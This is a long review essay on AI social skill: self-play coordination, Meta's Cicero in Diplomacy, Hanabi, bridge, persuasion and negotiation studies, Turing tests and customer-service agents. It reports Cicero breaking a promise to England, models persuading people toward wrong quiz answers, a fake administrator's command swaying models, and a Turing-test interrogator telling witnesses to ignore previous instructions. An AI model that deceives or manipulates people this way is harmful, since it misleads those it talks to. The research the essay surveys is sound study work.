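| **You press B** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **You press C** | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A program that learns by self-play starts by pressing at random. A and B each earn it 3.3 points on average and C earns 3, so it soon stops pressing C. A and B are then equally good until, by chance, it presses one slightly more often. If it presses A 55% of the time, A earns 5.5 and B earns 4.5, so it presses A more and more often until it presses nothing else. It then scores 10, the best possible result, every time it plays with a copy of itself.

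A second program, trained in the same way from a different random start, is as likely to settle on B as on A, so pairs of separately trained programs will average 5 points. If people have a habit of pressing B, the first program will score nothing with them. Two strangers who noticed that nothing distinguishes A from B could both press C and get 9, but programs trained by self-play stop pressing C almost at once. All three matching pairs are equilibria, but unlike in heads-up poker, it matters which one a program finds, because a player has to use the same one as their partner.

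*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in real systems. Programs that learned to negotiate by talking to each other did well at their task, but in a language that people could not interpret. In the board game Diplomacy, one self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, because its play did not fit what potential allies expected. More computing power would not have helped. Pluribus did learn six-player poker from self-play, but Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this worked because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

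### How Cicero plays Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. A player who holds more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit attacking an equally strong defender fails, but a neighbour can order its own unit to support the attack, so players can rarely expand without help. Agreements are not binding, so long-term trust can be critical, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes.

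Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, plays Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning program. Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on these messages. With only this training, it would have imitated the website's users, so they labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. The model learned to write messages that fit a given set of moves. During play, the planning program supplies the moves. If the plan is for Italy to take Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model asks Austria for that support.

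The planning program also has to predict what the other players will do. It starts from a second model that imitates people and has read the conversation so far. It then adjusts the imitation model's predictions towards moves that would benefit the player:

probability of move *a* ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) ÷ λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose the move, Q(*a*) is what the move is worth to that player, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human behaviour. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives withdrawal an 80% chance and attack 20%, and attacking is worth one unit more to England. The predicted chance of an attack is then 22% with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1 and 93% with λ = 0.25. The value of England's attack depends on everyone else's moves, so the program repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

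This lets Cicero respond to promises without assuming that all of them will be kept. In one position, Cicero, playing France, was at war with England and proposed a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw and moved its own fleet away. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack. When England offered to leave only if Cicero abandoned two territories, the planner rejected the offer because it would have left Cicero too exposed.

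Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to estimate how good each position is, but penalised the program for straying too far from human play. That penalty addresses the problem in the button game, because a program kept close to human play will learn to press B if people press B. The researchers also added filters to block messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would give too much away.

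### The 40 online games

Cicero played 40 games against 82 human opponents in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% and its opponents averaged 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's, and an average player would score 14.3%.

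Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. This is strong play, but at least one regular player in the league did better, and the league was not limited to the world's best players. Bakhtin and colleagues rightly describe Cicero's performance as "human-level".

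The players weren't told that one of them was a program until the experiment was over, though the website had told its users that it had taken part in AI research. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time limit helped Cicero pass as human, because people in a hurry also make odd mistakes. They expected serious Diplomacy, which often allows much longer for each turn, to be a harder test.

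### Did its messages matter, and were they honest?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games in which the players knew from the start that they would face a program. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24.

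Cicero also held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally strong. Twenty wins would then have had a probability of about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that Cicero beat some top players. Speed may have helped it again, since turns lasted ten minutes and each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages a game, while each person sent about 107.

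Winning at Diplomacy doesn't show that a program is good at talking. To test how much Cicero's messages help it, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Some of these three wrote normally, some could only pass on information about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's messages therefore made little difference among copies of Cicero, but the experiment didn't test how much they help against people.

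In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked each player to enter their planned moves before negotiating. They counted persuasion as successful if the player then switched to a move someone had suggested. They also used a program to find broken promises.

| Who wrote to whom | Messages that broke a promise | Suggestions that changed the recipient's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
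| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when dealing with other people. Distrust may explain this as much as the quality of Cicero's arguments, because players knew a program was present and got better at identifying it as the game went on. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Their suspicions were mostly wrong, and they spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people.

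Players also admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller gap.

The broken-promise figures are rough. About half of the flagged cases that experts checked were false alarms, and the detector could catch lies only about specific moves, not about alliances. Cicero's low rate is still plausible, because the planning program gives the language model the moves that Cicero plans to make that turn. But Cicero revises its plan after every message, so it can break a promise that matched its plan at the time.

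Individual games can look worse than the averages. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the area. Cicero's design may explain this. Its messages follow its real plan only for the current turn. For later turns, it relies on a model that imitates human players, who lie in this game.

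### The 2021 forecast

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In its entry for 2025, AIs play Diplomacy as well as human experts. In the story, developers build the player around a giant pretrained model, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning. To stop it adapting only to other AIs, they have it play large numbers of people on a new website that attracts a million players.

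If Cicero counts, the milestone came about three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this among the few things he got wrong, since AI "first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022". He seems to have overestimated what the task required. Cicero's language model was far smaller than the giant models he had in mind, and its developers used records of past games in place of his million players.

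In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he reviewed the essay and was less willing to count Cicero. He said Cicero was "kind of cheating" because it matched people only if they didn't know it was an AI. As he remembered it, Meta's tests had suggested that players who knew could trick it into giving up its position. The games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran are evidence against this, because Cicero won even though the players knew it was an AI. People also changed its plans less than half as often as they changed each other's. But several copies of Cicero played in each game, so nobody has tested a single copy against six strong players who know it is an AI.

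In his story, Kokotajlo also wrongly predicted that AI assistants would grow out of the Diplomacy work in 2026. He told Collier that companies had instead trained their models on coding, mathematics and web research.

### Diplomacy with general language models

More recent work on Diplomacy has mostly tested programs against each other. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the version without messages. In each test game, the model played one seat and copies of another program played the other six. It won 22.3% of games against a set of opponents that included a version of Cicero, while a player only as strong as its opponents would win at most one in seven, or 14.3%. None of the programs used the search that makes Cicero stronger in these games, but a separate test included it.

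In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general models play the full game of Diplomacy, including messages, without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, a basic error that a strong human player would seldom make.

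These results depend heavily on the instructions. Models tended to leave their units where they were. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the original instructions, and nine when Duffy and colleagues forcefully told it to attack.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether friendship holds a model back. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2's score by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points. They suggest that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, but a rough calculation from their p-values shows that chance could easily explain the difference between the two leads.

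In another experiment, a model playing Turkey in Diplomacy had one round of messages to win over six powers that considered it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these approaches and changed attitudes more than twice as much. All six powers were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and few people would obey such a command. No general language model seems to have played a published series of games against strong human players.

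### Hanabi

Allies in Diplomacy are also rivals, but Hanabi is fully cooperative. Two to five players try to lay cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited number of hints, which may only name a colour or a number. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Two copies of a program can share a convention that "red" means "play your newest card", which an unfamiliar partner would not know.

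In *Other-Play*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reported that one of the strongest self-play programs for Hanabi scored about 24 with its own copy but only about 2.5 with separately trained versions of itself. They then trained a program whose copies saw the colours shuffled differently, so that any convention tied to a particular colour failed. In the button game, shuffling the labels A and B would cut the average reward for pressing either one to 5 and make C the best choice. Twenty people who played Hanabi with both programs averaged about 9 points with the ordinary one and about 16 with the new one.

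People don't necessarily prefer to play with a higher-scoring program. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with the new type of program and with a simpler one that followed hand-written rules. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner.

The best evidence comes from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied much the same idea as Cicero. The program learned a model of human players from records of their games, then learned to play well with that model without straying far from human habits. When each partnered a varied group of strangers, the program scored higher than human experts did. We can't tell from this how it compares with a practised pair of champions who know each other's conventions.

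### Bridge

Bridge also relies on conventions, but two partners compete against another pair. The players first bid to decide how many tricks one side must win, and they use their bids as a code to describe their cards. One member of the side that wins the bidding, the declarer, then plays their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table.

In March 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, played against eight bridge world champions in Paris. Over 800 deals, split into 80 sets of ten, NooK did better in 67 sets, or about 84%, which is far too many to put down to luck.

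The match left out the bidding, and NooK and the champions played only as declarer, so they never had to defend with a partner. They played the same cards separately against the same two bridge programs, which were weaker than expert humans. NooK therefore beat the champions at the one part of bridge that a player handles alone. The result is still impressive, since a declarer must infer hidden cards from how the opponents play.

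Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) trained a program that bid better than WBridge5, a former computer bridge champion, in another contest between machines. A program that learned to bid with a copy of itself could also have trouble complying with the rules, which require partners to explain their conventions to opponents who ask. No program appears to have beaten a top human pair in a published match of full bridge, so Nick Bostrom's 2014 judgment that programs equalled the best bridge players seems overstated.

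### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time, each player controlling one character. OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, by having it play against itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then played the public online and won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

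Bakhtin and colleagues explain why playing in teams of five wasn't a severe test of teamwork. Teammates can share everything they know, so five copies of the AI act like one player controlling five characters. The game then has the same structure as a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play works.

Mixed teams are a better test of cooperation. At the April 2019 event, OpenAI also staged a game with people and copies of the program on both teams. The program had trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI said it was surprised by how well the mixed teams worked. One possible reason is that helping a teammate in Dota 2 mostly means going to the right place and attacking the right enemy, which doesn't require signals agreed in advance. But this was a single exhibition game with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how good a teammate the program was.

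### Werewolf and other games of hidden roles

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves eliminate someone each night, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove a suspect. The werewolves must lie convincingly while the villagers work out whom to trust.

Game Arena, which also runs the poker contests, added Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly reports that two of Google's own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, held the top two places. The models could detect when a player's votes did not match their public claims. But they played only other models. As with the poker rankings, a model can lead because its opponents are easy to deceive, and its lies might not work on people.

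People have played against programs in a similar game, The Resistance: Avalon. DeepRole, which Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues described in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), combines self-play with counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the strong poker programs. It joined five-player games on a public website and did better than the human players, both as a teammate and as an opponent. It did not talk, and worked out roles from votes and mission results. Its human opponents were ordinary users of the site, and nobody has shown that it could beat the best players, who also use conversation.

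### Which games have machines won against top players?

| Game and program | People involved | Did it beat the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | Five world champions, then thousands of the public | Yes, with 17 characters allowed |
| Bridge, NooK (2022) | Eight world champions | Yes, but only as declarer and only through shared program opponents |
| Diplomacy, Cicero (2022) | 82 opponents who did not know, then 69 seats for players who did | Beat some top players in fast games; second of 19 league regulars |
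| Hanabi, human-regularised program (2022) | A varied group of partners | Scored higher than experts who partnered the same group |
| Avalon, DeepRole (2019) | Users of a public website | Not tested |
| Diplomacy, general language models (2025) | None | Not tested |
| Werewolf, Game Arena models (2026) | None | Not tested |

Dota 2 is the only one of these games in which a program beat a reigning world champion team, and copies of the program made up the whole team, so it didn't need human allies. Among programs that play games involving conversation, Cicero comes closest, though its wins seem to have come more from its tactics than from its messages. No program in the table has beaten the best human players mainly by persuading or deceiving them.

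## Do AI systems now persuade, negotiate and converse better than people?

In October 2023, the month of the third survey by Grace and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

The forecast gives an order but no dates, and it does not define "superhuman persuasion". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, ranks persuaders as typical person, professional or best person alive, and adds a level for systems beyond all of them. Linch counts diplomacy, television appearances and the invention of new ideologies as persuasion, but researchers have mostly measured only whether a few minutes of text chat with a stranger changes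 someone's mind.

### Against ordinary people

Early comparisons of language models with human persuaders had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which the models matched or beat people and others in which they lost, and attributes much of the variation to context.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute text debates on American political and social issues, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

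When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that participants would move towards their opponent's side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such details (95% interval 26% to 161%). At those odds, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive debater in 64% (1.81 ÷ 2.81) of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the details, the odds were only 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People who received the details did no better than people who didn't.

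The original paper also concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04. GPT-4 with personal details beat ordinary people, but it might have done nearly as well without them.

This was a weak human benchmark, since the debaters were ordinary participants with no reward for winning. GPT-4 was also handicapped, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with money for correct answers, while chatting with a partner who argued for one of two answers to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned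 money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. About half of the assigned answers were wrong.

Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. That rose to 82% when Claude argued for right answers and 78% when a person did. It fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and 62% when a person did.

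Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the last. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards, but they didn't become warier of human partners in the same way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not do significantly better than the human persuaders overall. So by 2025, at least one model was better than motivated members of the public at persuading strangers, though perhaps not at keeping their trust.

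### Against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the hardest test so far. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. These experiments compared the change in rating with that of people who had discussed a neutral topic with ChatGPT.

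The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to rely on information, the most effective approach in experiments with 76,977 people reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to people with a strong claim to expertise. One group was made up of the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. A further group of professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

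| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but they improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

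Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because a group average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best of the 275 people was four points behind the AI. These estimates are rough because each persuader had only about 20 conversations, but there is no sign that anyone in the experiment was as good as the AI.

### Why did the AI win?

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. Over six exchanges, that adds up to roughly 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debaters.

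Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI's messages and delays about as long as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

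So the AI makes more arguments than a champion debater in the same time, but doesn't seem to choose better ones. Discounting its wins for that reason would also mean discounting those of a chess program that wins by examining more positions. Speed is a real advantage wherever people argue by text, but the result may not carry over to speech, where the persuader can't go faster than the listener can follow.

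The experiment may also have exaggerated the gap. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. People who could paste in prepared arguments and evidence, as real campaigners can, might have narrowed the gap.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so an AI that persuades by making more claims could leave people better or worse informed, depending on the model.

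### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

People who change their opinion on a survey don't necessarily act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

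The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. There were too few data points to rule out a moderate relationship. But the information-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

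Those experiments had no human persuaders, so they show that AI can change behaviour but not that it does so better than people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) also had no human persuaders. Between 22% and 61% of its participants chose a sponsored book, depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

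That is more than three times as much, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. However, the stakes were tiny, and giving away a windfall of a few pence is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment.

### Does this carry over to the real world?

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants in the three opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept a lead of 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

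A larger problem is that the participants were paid to take part in a conversation. Part of a canvasser's skill is getting a stranger to stop and listen, but the experiments provided listeners for both the AI and human persuaders. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this is why the laboratory results have not led to real-world influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks influence is harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

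The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and people may listen more to a friend or a doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, politicians and negotiators might have done better than the people they tested. They are less worried about having tested only text, because recent experiments found that video adds little to political messages. However, nobody in their study argued face to face.

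AI is now better than the typical person and the professional at persuading willing strangers by text, and it has beaten some of the world's best debaters at this. Those debaters are not necessarily the best persuaders, though, since they train to win over judges in formal contests. There is no good evidence that AI has matched the best people at persuasion in Linch's broad sense.

A narrow version of Altman's forecast has therefore come true. The order he predicted also looks right, because the winning models were not superhuman at everything. Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the canvassers, lost clearly to a purpose-built poker program. We can't tell whether persuasion came "well before" general superhuman ability until somebody builds a system with that ability.

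### Negotiation

Negotiation is harder to score than persuasion because both sides can gain from a deal. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price in between creates a joint gain, or surplus, of $10,000, and the price determines how they divide it. A negotiator who accepts every offer that beats their own limit will close every deal, but a tough opponent will take nearly all of the surplus.

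This matters for language models because they tend to be agreeable. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites work by Kirshner and colleagues in which AI agents bargained much as people do but were more inclined to agree, and reached deals that were more efficient but less fair.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found the same weakness in a bargaining task with a $225,000 floor for the seller. People consistently settled at the midpoint of $230,000. Two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, drifted to $225,000 whether they played buyer or seller, which leaves the seller no gain above the floor. Some models playing the seller also revealed the lowest price they would take, against their instructions. These models were small and cheap even in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

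*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people, language models and programs that calculate optimal offers play the same trading games. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total surplus. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. The groups played separately, so we don't know who would have gained if they had bargained with each other, but people might have exploited the models' caution.

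Much of the other research tests machines bargaining only with each other, as in a negotiation competition at MIT. Such contests can rank AI agents, but their results may not apply to people. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $350, and the seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused and asked for $375. The buyer then offered less than $350 and still got a deal. The paper predicts that a human seller would have held firm.

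Newer models seem to negotiate better than older ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared AI agents in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical benchmark for rational negotiators. More capable models captured more of the available surplus and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. But these results don't show whether the models negotiate better than people, because the benchmark is theoretical and the counterparts were also AI agents.

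Language models have roughly matched typical people on total surplus. None of these studies tested a model against a professional negotiator, so they give no basis for saying AI has surpassed professionals, let alone the best negotiators. If anything, the Diplomacy games are evidence against it, since people changed each other's plans about twice as often as Cicero did.

### Passing for a person

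In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine conversation. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which claim to be human, and tries to work out which is telling the truth. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably identify the person.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-way Turing test with 284 people, some undergraduates and some recruited online. Interrogators talked to a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

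| Machine | Instructions | How often interrogators thought it was the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a specified character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a specified character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Convince the interrogator | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the interrogator | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the interrogator | 21% |

The instructions made more difference than the choice of model. They described a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, used some slang, left out full stops and often replied in fewer than five words. GPT-4.5 passed easily with that description but did worse than chance without it. Jones and Bergen answer the objection that the people who wrote the character deserve the credit by saying that developers could train a model to behave this way by default. That is reasonable, but "GPT-4.5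 passed the Turing test" is still an incomplete description because it leaves out the instructions.

The interrogators didn't question the witnesses very hard. They had no reward for a correct verdict, and a typical game lasted only eight messages. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games, while only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators identified the machine more often when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Experts with an hour and a cash prize might do much better, and nobody has shown that a model would fool them.

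Speech also seems harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified spoken dialogues about 73% of the time. The interrogators who talked by text with GPT-4.5 while it played a character were right in only 27% of games.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time. This doesn't show that it converses better than people, because the score measures how closely a witness fits an interrogator's idea of a person. GPT-4.5 succeeded partly by hiding its abilities, since its instructions told it not to have wide knowledge or pretend to. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something.

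An AI that seems more human can even perform worse. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted their AI to short, slow messages, people rated it as more human but less persuasive, and they enjoyed talking to it less. Participants in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues correctly identified GPT-4 about three times in four, but it was still at least as persuasive as human opponents.

Ratings by the people in a conversation are better evidence of skill. In the donation experiment, participants found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, although being persuaded may have influenced their ratings. This suggests AI has surpassed some professionals in one kind of short, purposeful conversation. Researchers have no agreed way to score ordinary conversation and no obvious human champion to compare AI with.

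## How close is AI to surpassing people in service, care and teaching?

Claude beat professional canvassers in conversations that lasted a few minutes and ended with a donation of a few pence. Operators on a bank's telephone line also have short conversations with strangers, but they have to find the right account, follow the bank's rules and fix whatever has gone wrong. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could do this job "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans." They say the job includes many one-off tasks, such as helping to order a replacement bank card or explaining part of the bank's website, so a system that handles only the most common requests would fall short.

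### Has AI met the telephone-banking milestone?

The closest evidence comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that help the bank's customers with card deliveries, debts, credit limits, card management and product questions. The card-delivery agent does almost exactly what the milestone describes. It looks up where the card is, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers to issue a new card if the problem remains.

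Nubank asks customers right after a contact how likely they are to recommend the company, then calculates a net promoter score, which is the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones. In a large randomised test, the new AI agent for card delivery scored 37 points higher than earlier versions, and the share of customers who got help without a human rose by 29 percentage points. The agent still scored 10 points below Nubank's expert human staff. Three of the other agents also came within about 10 points of the experts, but the one that dealt with debts was further behind.

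The milestone requires AI to match human operators in general, not experts, so a gap of a few points might still meet it. But Nubank didn't randomly assign customers to the AI or to a person. It scored the two separately, and the AI hands a customer over to a person when its confidence is low.

Such scores can be misleading. Suppose 60 customers have easy problems and 40 have hard ones, and human staff satisfy 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 74 people in all. An AI then takes over the easy problems and satisfies 80% of those customers, while staff keep the hard ones. The AI's satisfaction rate is now 80% and the staff's is 50%, but only 68 people are satisfied. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise its scores by sending hard cases to people, so the real gap at Nubank may be larger than the published one.

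*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem through a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 text chats in August 2024. In the second half of the month, 302 of the workers supervised an AI that answered standardised requests, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of the chats were standardised enough for the AI.

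The AI cut the average duration of those chats by 17%. Customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To see why, Wang and colleagues matched each chat that the AI started with a similar one that a person handled from the beginning.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Rating (out of 5) | Repeat contacts |
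|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished without help | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software called in a person because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Software called in a person because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

When the AI finished a chat alone, it seems to have solved the problem about as often as a person would have, in about a third of the time, but customers liked it much less. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style of communication. If so, on easy requests the AI met the milestone's condition about competence but failed the one about annoyance. It finished just over a third of those requests alone, or about 2% of all chats if the same share held for every worker.

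The human workers didn't perform especially well either. Across all the chats, most of which people handled, the average rating was 3.57 and 43% of customers came back within a week. Workers also caused some of the damage in the last row, because they replied more slowly and wrote less when they took over an upset customer from the AI than they did after other handovers. The system dates from 2024, and Nubank's gain of 37 points over its own earlier agents suggests how much can change between versions.

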